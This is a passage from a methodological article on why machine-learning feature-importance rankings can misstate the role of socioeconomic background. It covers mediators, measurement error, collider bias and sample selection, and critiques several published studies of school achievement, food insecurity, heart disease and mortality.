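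The most direct check is to replace the mediator's current measure with a better one, such as a register entry instead of a survey answer, and see whether background's score falls. If no better measure exists, an analyst can add noise to the current one. Adding enough to lower the reliability of schooling from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise background's importance from 0.087 to 0.147. A steep rise like this suggests that the error already in the data may matter too. Simulation and extrapolation extends the trend back to zero error to estimate the coefficient there, but the analyst must know how large the original error is. Schuler and colleagues also list structural equation models, which combine several imperfect measures of a mediator. They warn that correction can make estimates less precise, so it isn't always an improvement in a small sample.

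### An unmeasured cause of schooling and the outcome

Error in measuring the mediator raises background's score, but a missing variable can lower it. Suppose the model omits perseverance (U), which helps people at school and also later in life, whatever their attainment. For simplicity, assume it is unrelated to family background.

M = 0.5S + 0.4U + noise

Y = 0.1S + 0.6M + 0.3U + noise

S, M and U each have variance 1. The total effect of background is still 0.4, and its direct effect is still 0.1. The analyst has no data on U and trains the model on S and M as before.

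The model's coefficient on background (S) compares people with the same attainment (M) but different backgrounds. Someone from a poor family who reached that attainment had less help from home, and so probably had more perseverance (U). At equal M, people whose background is one standard deviation lower have on average 0.267 more U. This extra perseverance raises their outcomes, which hides part of the disadvantage.

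coefficient on S = 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.02

coefficient on M = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.533 = 0.76

This distortion is called collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others affect, as background (S) and perseverance (U) both affect schooling (M) here. Adding schooling to the model means comparing people with equal schooling, and among them background and perseverance become related, even though they are unrelated in the whole population.

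The permutation importance of background falls from 0.02 to 0.0008, while schooling's rises from 0.72 to 1.16, over 1,400 times as high as background's. If perseverance had an effect of 0.375 on the outcome instead of 0.3, background's score would be zero. With a still larger effect, background's coefficient would turn negative, and its score would rise again because the score depends on the square of the coefficient. These directions depend on perseverance raising both schooling and the outcome. If it raised one and lowered the other, background's coefficient would be too high.

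Akimova, Breen and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores*, showed the bias for another early cause. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic differences to predict a trait such as educational attainment. In their simulations, the score affected an environmental variable, which affected the outcome, and an unmeasured factor affected both the environmental variable and the outcome. The coefficient on the score was too low and the one on the environment too high. The bias in the score's coefficient grew with the score's correlation with the environment and with the strength of the unmeasured factor.

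Akimova and colleagues also estimated the size of collider bias in a published analysis of how much people's jobs involve interactive, nonroutine tasks. The coefficient on a polygenic score for education had dropped from 0.185 to 0.055 after the original researchers added years of schooling and parental education. Akimova and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the score and schooling, and an unmeasured factor that correlated at 0.25 with both schooling and job tasks. Under these modest assumptions, collider bias would account for 0.021 of the drop, or 16 percent, which is enough to matter but leaves most of the drop with another explanation. The estimate would change if the assumed correlations were different.

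Tree-based models also reassign a missing variable's importance to the features that remain. Finch (2021), in *The Impact of Variable Omission on Variable Importance Measures*, simulated an outcome from five features, then removed an important one and retrained single trees, random forests and boosted trees. Features that correlated or interacted with the missing one gained importance. In the running example, schooling gains importance because it correlates with perseverance, the missing variable, while background does not.

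Good predictions don't rule out this problem. Schooling and background together explain 0.59 of the variance in Y when U is present, compared with 0.43 in the original example, because schooling now carries information about perseverance. Akimova and colleagues found the same inflation of explained variance in their simulations.

An analyst who suspects such a factor can add a measure of it and see whether background's score rises. The result is clear only if background does not affect the factor. If growing up in a secure home builds perseverance, for example, perseverance is also a mediator. When no measure exists, the analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

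### Poorly measured background

Measurement error in background usually lowers its importance score. If S is recorded with a reliability of 0.7 and schooling is measured without error, background's permutation importance falls from 0.02 to 0.012. Coarse coding has a similar effect. Splitting a normally distributed S into two categories, above and below average, halves its importance in a linear model to 0.010. Error in background also lowers the estimate of its total effect, which error in the mediator does not do. With a reliability of 0.7, a regression of Y on recorded background alone gives an estimate of 0.28 instead of 0.4.

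Errors in both variables do not cancel out. If background and schooling each have a reliability of 0.7, background scores 0.054, still well above the correct 0.02. Improving only one measure can increase the bias. Modalsli and Vosters show that when parents' income contains error, averaging grandparents' income over more years biases the grandparent coefficient further upward. A researcher might think that better data had uncovered a real effect.

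These calculations assume random error. If low-achieving students underreport the number of books at home, for instance, their answers partly measure achievement, and the estimated association between background and achievement can be too large. Comparing students' answers with their parents' can reveal this problem. Retraining the model with a more detailed measure of background shows how much the coarse coding matters.

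### Samples that contain only graduates

Many datasets include only people who reached an outcome that their background influenced. An employer's records cover the people it hired, and an alumni survey covers people who finished a degree. Suppose S and M are normally distributed and a sample contains only the 30 percent of people with the highest attainment.

If attainment is still a feature, the coefficients remain 0.1 and 0.6, but attainment varies much less among graduates. Attainment's permutation importance falls from 0.72 to 0.19, while background's falls only from 0.02 to 0.016. Background therefore looks more important relative to attainment than it does in the full population.

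Analysts often drop attainment because everyone in the dataset has the same degree. The resulting model resembles the one with S alone, in which background had a coefficient of 0.4 and an importance of 0.32. Among graduates, however, the coefficient is only 0.20 and the importance 0.064, because restricting the sample to graduates removes most of the differences in attainment through which background affects the outcome. If perseverance also affects both attainment and the outcome, the coefficient falls to 0.14, because selecting people by their schooling causes collider bias even when schooling isn't one of the features.

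Schuler and colleagues give a related example in which the exposure is childhood socioeconomic status and the outcome is school grades. Both influence whether someone has a degree at 25, so a study that recruits only graduates distorts the relation between socioeconomic status and grades. A graduate from a poor family probably needed better grades to earn a degree.

The analyst can't detect the selection from the ranking alone, and has to find out how people entered the dataset and compare its spread of schooling and background with census figures. If data on the excluded people exist, retraining on everyone shows how much the selection affects the ranking.

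### Features with many distinct values

Impurity importance can be too high for features with many distinct values. Such a feature gives a tree many places to split, and some of those splits will separate people's outcomes by chance. These splits still raise the feature's score because it is calculated from the same data used to choose them.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *MDI+*, derive the part of this bias that would remain even if the splits were fixed in advance:

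expected score = score without noise + noise variance × number of splits on the feature ÷ number of people

If Y has variance 1 in the running example, its noise variance is 0.57. In a tree grown on 1,000 people, 50 splits on a detailed background index would add about 0.029 to the index's importance score through noise alone, while five splits on a coarse index would add 0.003. The actual increases would be larger because the tree chooses the splits that happen to fit the noise best.

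*Random forest variable importance in R*, a DataScience+ post that an AI system wrote and published without human editing, includes code for a model that predicted energy use for 2,583 Chicago buildings from five real features and four columns of random noise. A noise column with 50 categories ranked second of nine on impurity importance, above location, floor area and age. It ranked eighth on permutation importance, which used data that each tree had not seen. In a separate test, a noise column with 50 categories scored twelve times as high as one with two categories.

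The effect on background depends on how the survey codes it. Parental education in four levels is at a disadvantage against a finely graded test score, while a father's occupation in 50 categories has an advantage over both. Readers of published rankings should check which score the researchers used, because impurity importance is the default for random forests in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Permutation importance on new data avoids the problem. An analyst can also add a shuffled copy of the background column as an extra feature before training, to see how much importance a meaningless column with the same values receives.

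### Symptoms and checks

Several of these influences can be present at once and can offset each other, so an ordinary-looking score does not rule them out.

| Symptom | Likely influence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Several background measures all score low | They share one coefficient | Shuffle them together, or retrain without the whole group |
| Background's score falls when a better measure of schooling becomes available | Error in the mediator | Add noise to schooling and see how fast background's score rises; correct for known reliability |
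| Background's coefficient is near zero or negative, and schooling's is unexpectedly large | An unmeasured cause of schooling and the outcome | Add a measure of the suspected cause if background does not affect it; otherwise run a sensitivity analysis |
| Background scores low even without any mediators in the model | Error or coarse coding in background | Use a more detailed measure; compare answers from parents and children |
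| People in the sample have unusually similar schooling | Selection on a mediator | Compare the sample with the population; retrain on everyone if possible |
| Background's rank differs sharply between impurity and permutation importance | The number of distinct values | Use permutation importance on new data; add a shuffled copy of the column before training |

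## What published rankings show about socioeconomic background

In the running example, background's permutation importance falls from 0.32 to 0.02 when the analyst adds schooling to the model. If real data behave the same way, background should rank high in studies whose features include few strong mediators and low in studies that include many. Several published rankings fit this pattern, and one clearly does not. But the studies also differ in country, age group, algorithm and measure of background, so comparing two analyses of the same data with different features gives better evidence than comparing two separate studies.

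### Test scores without earlier test scores

An earlier test score is about the strongest mediator a model of school achievement can contain. Family background affects what a child knows at 11, and that affects what she learns next.

In *Explainable AI for Predicting and Understanding Mathematics Achievement*, Liu and Dai (2025) predicted the PISA 2018 maths scores of 67,329 students in ten countries, including Finland, Japan, Argentina and the Philippines. They used 24 features, which included no earlier scores or grades. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and ranked the features by the tree models' importance scores and by SHAP. PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status came at or near the top in every country. The other features that usually reached the top three were weekly learning time in maths and how hard students said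 they had tried on the test. The best model explained no more than 38 percent of the variance in scores in any country.

Some of the 24 features, such as study time, learning goals and a sense of belonging at school, could be mediators, but socioeconomic background keeps most of its importance score when the mediators are weak.

Mother's and father's education ranked in the middle. Liu and Dai suggest that their effects may be "mediated through the composite SES index", but the OECD calculates that index partly from parental education. The model therefore received the same information twice, and most of the importance was assigned to the index. Liu and Dai conclude that family status dominates and that closing socioeconomic gaps would probably raise achievement a good deal.

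Tertulino and Alencar (2025), in *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance*, also ranked socioeconomic status first. They used SAEB, Brazil's national school assessment, to predict whether a student scored above or below average in Portuguese and maths in 2023. Their 17 features described students, teachers, schools and principals, and again did not include an earlier test. The top feature by SHAP was the average socioeconomic level of the school's students, and parents' education also ranked high. They conclude that systemic factors have a greater impact than individual ones.

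The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. The school's socioeconomic level averages parental education and household goods over all its students, which removes much of the error in any one student's answers. The student's own family background is split into separate variables, such as mother's education, father's education, the number of bedrooms and whether there is a computer. Each is a coarse measure, and the importance of family background is divided among them.

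The model's accuracy is also a problem. The random forest classified 90.2 percent of the test records correctly, while three kinds of boosted trees classified only 62 to 64 percent correctly. Tertulino and Alencar attribute the gap to running the boosted trees with default settings. Duplicate records are another possible cause. The researchers joined students to teachers by school and class, so a student whose class had two teachers in the survey would appear twice unless they removed the copies. A random split could then put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. The forest classified 99.98 percent of its training records correctly, so it would probably classify a copy of one correctly too. Socioeconomic level's first place in the ranking agrees with the PISA result but is weak evidence on its own.

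### One German test predicted from two distances

*How the Predictors of Math Achievement Change Over Time* (Lavelle-Hill, Frenzel and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 3,425 students at secondary schools in Bavaria from Year 5, when their average age was 11.7, to Year 9. The 105 predictors include the student's previous maths test score, grades, IQ test score, motivation, teaching, home life and school track (which of Bavaria's three types of secondary school the student attended).

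Earlier maths achievement was one of the strongest predictors throughout. Socioeconomic background had a much smaller role, but the researchers did not rank it separately in the main results. They measured it by parents' occupation, in six classes, and grouped it with age, sex, country of birth, home language and several other facts about the student. They scored each group by summing the absolute SHAP values of its features, which favours groups with many features. For example, teachers' reports on their classrooms formed one of the highest-ranking groups, although no single report predicted much. Parents' expectations and help with maths, which may carry part of background's effect, formed a separate group.

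The researchers made two sets of predictions. In one set, they predicted one year ahead, from Year 5 to Year 6 and so on up to Year 9. In the other, they used only Year 5 features to predict one, two, three or four years ahead. Both sets include a prediction of the Year 9 test, so they can be compared on the same outcome, with the earlier maths score taken either one year or four years before it. The figures below are the share of variance each model explained in new data.

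| Features measured in | Earlier maths score alone | With school track | With all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Year 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Together, the features other than the earlier score and the track add 0.02 when measured in Year 8 and 0.07 when measured in Year 5. Part of the difference is because the Year 8 score leaves less to explain, but the contribution also doubles as a share of what remains, from 8 to 16 percent. The Year 5 answers about motivation and teaching were also four years old by then, which should have made them less useful.

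Mediation would produce this pattern. By Year 8, a student's maths score already reflects much of what home, motivation and ability contributed earlier, so measuring those things again adds little. But the comparison covers all of these features together, so it doesn't isolate parental occupation. The samples also differ, with 2,188 students in the Year 8 analysis and 1,398 in the other.

School track is also a likely mediator if family background affects which type of school a child enters. Track in Year 5 was more important for predicting later tests, particularly those in Years 8 and 9.

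Lavelle-Hill and colleagues write that some causes may have had low importance because the model also contained their mediators. They give the example of IQ, which had low importance although it correlated at 0.63 with earlier maths achievement, and they infer that its effect ran through that achievement. However, students took both tests in the same year, so a third factor that raised both scores could also explain the correlation. The researchers also note that their model did not rely much on demographic features, and suggest that earlier achievement, track and classroom context could already explain the differences between demographic groups.

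### A change of rank without much change in score

Grade repetition is a weaker record of earlier achievement than a test score, but it is often the only one in a survey taken on a single day. It may also mediate the effect of socioeconomic background, since children from poor families may be more likely to repeat a year, and repeating may affect what they learn afterwards.

Delprato (2025), in *Identifying the Post-Pandemic Determinants of Low Performing Students in Latin America*, included socioeconomic background among 23 student and family features from PISA 2022 in ten countries. He compared students below level 1 with those at level 1 (16,236 students in all), and students at level 1 with those at level 2, which the OECD treats as basic proficiency (9,484 in all). He kept only students who were at the same level in maths, reading and science. For each comparison, he combined several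 algorithms into one model and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

| Feature | Below level 1 or level 1: score (rank) | Level 1 or level 2: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Index of family status | 0.311 (6) | 0.345 (1) |
| Repeated a year in primary school | 0.464 (1) | 0.090 (16) |
| Number of digital devices at home | 0.393 (2) | 0.230 (7) |
| Number of books at home | 0.224 (10) | 0.270 (5) |
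| Mother's education | 0.162 (19) | 0.174 (9) |
| Father's education | 0.183 (14) | 0.063 (20) |

Family status moves from sixth place to first, but its score rises only from 0.311 to 0.345. Most of the change in rank comes from other features losing importance. For example, 33 percent of students in the lowest group had repeated a year of primary school, against 9 percent at level 1 and 4 percent at level 2, so repetition separates the lowest group from level 1 much better than it separates level 1 from level 2. Both models used the same features, so the change does not come from adding or removing a mediator. Refitting the model for the lowest group without repetition would show how much repetition had lowered family status's score.

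The five measures of the home in the table overlap, so they also share credit. In the comparison involving the lowest group, their scores add up to 25 percent of the total for all 23 features, while repetition in primary and lower secondary school together accounts for 13 percent. In the other comparison, the figures are 28 and 5 percent. These sums are upper limits, since two features' contributions to the same student's prediction can partly cancel. Still, someone who read only the ranking for the lowest group would conclude that repetition affects the model's predictions most, when the home as a whole may well affect them more.

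Delprato put school features in separate models, so unlike in Brazil, they were not ranked against family features. The share of disadvantaged students in the school ranked seventh for the lowest group and second in the other comparison. When he ranked features within each country, repeating a grade in primary school was in the top ten in all ten countries, and family status was in the top ten in nine. He treats the leading features as determinants of low performance and recommends early action against repetition and financial support for poor students.

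### Adding one group of features to another

Two studies of adults each fitted a model with and without a likely mediator. Both measured people's current circumstances rather than the family they grew up in, so they provide evidence about socioeconomic status in general and only indirect evidence about background.

For *Predictors of persistent moderate and severe food insecurity in a longitudinal survey*, Gaitán-Rossi, Hernández-Solano and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,074 Mexican adults by phone in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They used twelve features from 2020 to predict which households would have moderate or severe food insecurity in both 2021 and 2022. They measured socioeconomic status with an index based on household assets. They trained six algorithms, first without the 2020 measure of food insecurity and then with it, and ranked the features by SHAP.

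Socioeconomic status ranked first in every algorithm when the 2020 measure of food insecurity was excluded. When that measure was added, it ranked first and socioeconomic status ranked second. Adding any feature that ranks first pushes every other feature down a place, so the drop alone does not show that a mediator displaced a cause. Socioeconomic status outranked the same ten features both times, which could happen whether its importance score halved or stayed the same.

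The coding of the data may also have helped the asset index and food insecurity in 2020 take the top two places. The asset index kept seven levels and food insecurity kept four, while the researchers reduced every other feature to two, including age and household size, which ranked lower.

The survey also had only 96 households with persistent food insecurity, so the researchers used synthetic oversampling, which creates artificial cases that resemble the real ones. The test data seems to have contained some of these artificial cases. With the 2020 measure alone, the models identified 68 percent of cases and 88 percent of non-cases, and were right 79 percent of the time overall. Those rates are possible only if about 45 percent of the test households were cases, compared with 9 percent of the households in the survey. The SHAP rankings were calculated from the same test data, so they would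 partly describe artificial households.

Gaitán-Rossi and colleagues read the result as a sign that structural poverty is "a fundamental determinant" of persistent food insecurity. The other features improved the random forest's predictions beyond what past food insecurity could achieve alone. The model's agreement with the true outcome, corrected for chance and with 1 as a perfect score, was 0.57 with only the 2020 food insecurity measure and 0.85 with all twelve features. The synthetic cases probably inflate these figures.

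In *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health in Cardiovascular Disease*, Muizelaar, Haas and colleagues (2026) give accuracy scores for each group of features and for both together. They linked Dutch medical records to government data on income, benefits and households, which gave them more than 58,000 entries for people at raised risk of heart disease, stroke or type 2 diabetes. They trained boosted trees to predict who would develop one of these conditions within five years. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who falls ill than to a random person who does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

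| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Social only | 0.691 |
| Biomedical only | 0.728 |
| Both | 0.738 |

A model with only the social features beats guessing by 0.191, but adding those features to the biomedical ones improves performance by only 0.010. That 0.010 is in effect a LOCO score for the whole social group. In the running example, background similarly explains 0.16 of the variance in the outcome by itself but adds only 0.0075 once the model includes schooling.

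Weight, blood sugar and cholesterol are plausible mediators between income and disease, but overlap in prediction does not establish mediation. The overlap could also arise because age is related to both income and cholesterol, or because poor health reduces income. Everyone in the sample already had a risk factor on record, such as obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, so the sample leaves out most healthy people and is selected on likely mediators.

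In the SHAP ranking of the same model, biomedical features contributed most on average, but some measures of income and benefits were among the most influential individual features. This may be partly because the researchers recorded both the latest and the highest value of each laboratory test, and kept results from family doctors and hospitals in separate columns, so the credit for one test could be split among several features. Muizelaar and colleagues conclude that a few social measures provide most of the added value, and that risk models should include them.

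### Childhood conditions and death in later life

In the US Health and Retirement Study, childhood circumstances rank low as predictors of death, and mediators in the model cannot be the reason. In *Predicting mortality from 57 economic, behavioral, social, and psychological factors*, Puterman, Weiss and colleagues (2020) analyzed deaths over six years among 13,611 adults in the study who were aged 52 to 104 at the start. They fitted a separate Cox regression for each factor. A Cox regression estimates a hazard ratio, and a ratio of 1.32, for instance, means a death rate 32 percent higher. Each model adjusted for age, sex, race or ethnicity and whether the person was born abroad, but included none of the other 56 factors.

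| Factor | Period | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Rank of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent financial difficulties | Adult | 1.32 (1.22–1.44) | 4 |
| History of unemployment | Adult | 1.32 (1.10–1.59) | 5 |
| History of food stamps | Adult | 1.28 (1.09–1.49) | 9 |
| Lower occupational status | Adult | 1.13 (1.03–1.25) | 27 |
| Lower wealth | Adult | 1.13 (0.98–1.30) | 28 |
| Lower income | Adult | 1.07 (0.88–1.30) | 43 |
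| Lower education | Adult | 1.07 (0.99–1.16) | 44 |
| Family received financial help | Childhood | 1.07 (0.96–1.19) | 45 |
| Father's lower occupational status | Childhood | 1.06 (0.98–1.14) | 47 |
| Father's lower education | Childhood | 0.98 (0.87–1.10) | 52 |
| Father unemployed | Childhood | 0.97 (0.89–1.05) | 53 |
| Mother's lower education | Childhood | 0.86 (0.77–0.97) | 57 |

With no adult conditions in the models, these ratios should include whatever effect childhood has through adult conditions. They are still close to 1.

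The gap between childhood and adult factors depends on which ones are compared. The adult factors near the top are signs of hardship, such as unemployment and food stamps. Adults' own education and income rank 43rd and 44th, just above the childhood measures, and their hazard ratios are almost the same as that for father's occupation.

Mother's education comes last only because Puterman and colleagues sorted the factors from the highest ratio to the lowest. People whose mothers had less education were less likely to die during the study, so the ratio for this factor was below 1. If the factors were ranked by how far their ratios were from 1 in either direction, mother's education would come about 20th.

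Puterman and colleagues suggest that some people who grew up poor may have died before they could join the study. Those who reached 69, the average age in the sample, may have been unusually healthy or lucky in other ways, which would hide or even reverse a harmful effect of childhood poverty. This is the same selection problem as in a sample of graduates. Many factors predicted death among people under 75 but few did among older people, which fits this explanation, although other aspects of old age could also produce that pattern. The researchers also mention the Great Depression and the Second World War as possible reasons for the odd results. Errors in recalling a father's job or education decades later would also pull the ratios towards 1. The study can't separate these explanations from the possibility that childhood circumstances have little effect on death rates at these ages. The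 researchers say that their results do not demonstrate such an effect, but they point to other research that finds early economic conditions important.

They also put all 57 factors into one lasso model, which dropped father's education and occupation. This could happen if adult conditions mediated their effects, but both had already shown little association with death. Childhood psychosocial adversity, which was measured separately from the family's economic position, ranked 16th on its own but entered the top ten behavioural and social factors in the lasso, while factors such as life satisfaction and discrimination fell in the ranking. An early-life factor can therefore rise in the ranking when later factors are added, if those later factors overlap more with each other than with it.

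The researchers also measured how much of the variation in mortality risk each group of factors explained beyond sex, race or ethnicity and place of birth. Childhood factors explained the least, an extra 1.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for adult socioeconomic conditions and 4.7 percent for health behaviours. All six groups together explained 9.5 percent, but their separate contributions add up to 15.1 percent, so more than a third of that sum is overlap.

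### Mediators or measurement

| Study | Strongest likely mediators among the features | Measure of status | Where it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Dai | Study time, learning goals | Composite index of the family | At or near the top of 24 |
| Tertulino and Alencar | None as strong as an earlier test | Composite index, averaged over the school | First of 17 |
| Delprato | Grade repetition | Composite index of the family | Sixth and first of 23 |
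| Lavelle-Hill and colleagues | Earlier maths score, grades, school track | Parents' occupation | In a group with a small contribution |
| Gaitán-Rossi and colleagues | Food insecurity in 2020, in one of two versions | Index of current assets | First of 11 without it, second of 12 with it |
| Muizelaar and colleagues | Weight, blood sugar, cholesterol | Current income and benefits, among others | Some measures near the top of several hundred |
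| Puterman and colleagues | None, since each factor had its own model | Separate facts about the parents | 45th to 57th of 57 |

Among the studies of schoolchildren, background ranks lower where the model contains a better record of earlier achievement. But the studies also measure background differently. Wherever socioeconomic status ranks first in the table, the researchers used an index that combines several pieces of information. The German study had only parents' occupation, and the American one entered each fact about the parents separately. An index usually contains less error than any of its parts, so it would tend to rank higher even if all the studies had included the same mediators. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues could test whether the mediators explain the low rank of parental occupation by refitting their model without the earlier maths scores, grades and track. If occupation stayed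 near the bottom, its rank would need another explanation.

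## Errors in reading a ranking as a causal account

Several of the studies in the table above end with policy advice, such as Delprato's call for early action against grade repetition. The advice may well be good, but the rankings alone can't justify it. To base it on them is to assume that a feature's importance to a model reflects the effect of changing that feature. Readers make the same assumption when they dismiss socioeconomic background because it ranks low.

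### A low rank read as a small effect

Someone who concludes from a low rank that background matters little assumes that every feature's score reflects a total effect. In the running example, the ranking lists the coefficient of 0.6 on schooling (M), which is a total effect, alongside the 0.1 on background (S), which is only a direct effect.

Epidemiologists know this mistake from regression tables. In many medical papers, Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists the coefficients from a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the error of reading all the coefficients as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of how HIV infection affects the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researcher includes them in the model. If the causal diagram is right, the HIV coefficient is a total effect. The smoking coefficient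 leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the age coefficient leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV infection.

Now suppose an unmeasured factor affects smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking also removes the unmeasured factor's influence on the comparison. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded, and the age coefficient has collider bias. So a model can correctly estimate the effect of the one variable it was designed to study while its estimates for all the others are wrong. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page, concludes that researchers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect. An importance ranking often has no main variable. The analyst enters whatever the survey recorded, and nobody has checked whether the model is suitable for estimating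 any particular feature's effect.

Grätz's objection to comparing parents' education with their occupation also applies to a person's own socioeconomic position. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers a regression of health on education, occupation and income, in which education affects occupation and both affect income. If income ranks highest, that may be only because it is last in the chain.

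In *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) used records of 2,963,888 births in California to measure the size of the error. Their main model estimated how preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, affects the risk of preterm birth. It also included three secondary exposures (previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education), along with the mother's body mass index, age, race and smoking. They then fitted separate models for the secondary exposures.

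| Exposure | What the main model estimates, under their diagram | Risk ratio in its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous preterm birth | Direct effect, without the part through preeclampsia | 10% higher |
| Alcohol abuse | Direct effect, confounded by drug abuse | 23% lower |
| Mother's education | Total effect | Less than 1% different |

Only the change for previous preterm birth corresponds to mediation, and it is a modest 10 percent. In the running example, the coefficient for background quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4 when the analyst removes schooling. The size of the error depends on how much of an effect runs through the mediators in the model, so the Californian figure can't be used as a general correction.

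The close agreement between the two models' estimates for education is less reassuring than it seems. The diagram treats education as having no effect on preeclampsia, although Bandoli and colleagues list low socioeconomic status among its risk factors. More importantly, the separate model for education still adjusts for smoking and body mass index. If education affects either of these, both models omit the part of its effect that passes through them, and their agreement does not show how large that part is. Similarly, an analyst who removes one mediator and sees no change in background's score could wrongly conclude that the score omits little of background's effect.

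### The top-ranked feature as a target

Choosing the top feature as the place to intervene assumes that the score reflects what would happen if someone changed it. An article in SHAP's own documentation tests this on invented data, where the true effects are known. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business. They trained boosted trees to predict from eight features which customers would renew. These were the three features with the highest SHAP importance:

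| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts go with fewer renewals | Small and positive | Sales staff offer more to customers who seem to need the product less |
| Advertising spend | More spending goes with more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | More reports go with more renewals | None | Customers who use and need the product more also report more bugs |

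A manager who acted on this ranking would cut discounts that help a little and buy advertising that has no effect. The advertising result is more dangerous than the one for bugs because it looks plausible, whereas nobody would introduce bugs to please customers.

Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, which removes whatever the other features predict from both a feature and the outcome, then estimates the relationship between what is left. For advertising, this correctly gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it still gave a large negative effect, because the data contain no measure of how much customers need the product.

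Sales calls are the feature that most resembles family background. In the simulation's code, one extra call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 by increasing the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.018 by making the customer feel more need for the product. The direct effect is about an eighth of the total. SHAP understated the effect of calls when interactions were also in the model. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

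The article advises analysts to control for a correlated feature when they can't tell whether it is a cause or a consequence. Its reasoning is that controlling for a consequence tends to hide real effects, while leaving out a confounder tends to create false ones. This is poor advice for socioeconomic background because most of the features that correlate with it describe later events. The order is therefore rarely in doubt, and controlling for all of these features hides the effect the analyst wants to measure.

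The SHAP values matched the true effect for one feature, the regional economy, because it was unrelated to the other features and to the hidden causes of renewal. Few variables in a survey of people's lives meet both conditions.

Even correct total effects aren't enough to choose the best target for intervention, because interventions differ in cost and reach. In the running example, an increase of one standard deviation raises the outcome by 0.6 for schooling and 0.4 for background. But if the same budget could raise schooling by 0.15 standard deviations or background by 0.3, spending it on background would raise the outcome by 0.12 instead of 0.09.

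### Testing explanations against known equations

The customer simulation is a single example, built to show failures. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, which began with a review of 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for similar cases. In 42.5 percent of the papers, and 16.1 percent of those in leading journals, researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the world rather than about the model.

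Wang and colleagues then simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, their correlation and the complexity of the equation. For each dataset, they searched for the most accurate model and compared its SHAP ranking with that of the true equation. The two usually agreed well, but in the worst datasets the rank correlation fell to about 0.5, mainly because features were correlated with each other. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other.

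One suggested check is to train several equally accurate models and see whether their rankings agree. Across the datasets, this agreement correlated at 0.79 with how close the SHAP ranking was to the true one. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a check, with a correlation of 0.09.

For a mediated cause, however, both the test and the check are too lenient. The correct answer in the test is the set of SHAP values for the true equation, which in the running example are 0.08 for background and 0.48 for schooling. A model that had learned this equation perfectly would pass, and ten such models would agree completely, but all their rankings would leave out the effect of background through schooling. The check can detect a model that has learned the wrong equation, but not a reader's mistake in treating the ranking from a correct one as a causal account.

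### Deleting background from the model

Socioeconomic background can influence a prediction through columns other than its own. A university might overlook this and cite background's low importance as evidence that its admissions model does not depend on it. It might even delete the background column to be safe.

After the university deletes S and retrains, the model is 0.65M, as in the LOCO calculation. Applicants whose background is one standard deviation higher have on average 0.5 more schooling, so their predictions are still higher by 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, compared with 0.4 before the deletion. Suppose the university admits the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predictions, and S and M are normally distributed.

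| | S in the model | S deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in prediction per standard deviation of background | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| Admission rate, background one standard deviation above average | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| Admission rate, background one standard deviation below average | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The deletion helps poorer applicants somewhat, but those from better-off families are still nearly six times as likely to get in.

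Whether the new model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues treat common definitions as different ways a protected attribute can be irrelevant. Four of these definitions give the results below when applied to background in the model 0.65M, with the variance of Y set to 1.

| Definition | What must not vary with background | Remaining difference per standard deviation |
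|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | The prediction, when only the background field changes | 0 |
| Demographic parity | Predictions across the whole population | 0.325 |
| Equalized odds | Predictions among people with the same actual outcome | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction, had the person grown up in a different family | 0.325 |

An importance score of zero shows only the result in the top row. The university may reply that schooling is a legitimate reason to admit someone, and many people would agree. But it would have to make that case for using schooling openly instead of citing the ranking.

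To make predictions unrelated to background, the university would need the column it deleted. It could then use only the part of schooling that background doesn't predict, with the model 0.6 × (M − 0.5S). That model explains 27 percent of the variance in the outcome, compared with 42 percent for schooling alone. The university also needs the column to measure the gap in admissions.

### Comparisons across time and place

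A lower rank in a later survey shows that background has become less important only if the two models have the same features, measured equally well, and background's effects through those features have not changed. A newspaper that overlooks these conditions might report a decline because background ranked third in a survey from 1990 and ninth in one from 2020.

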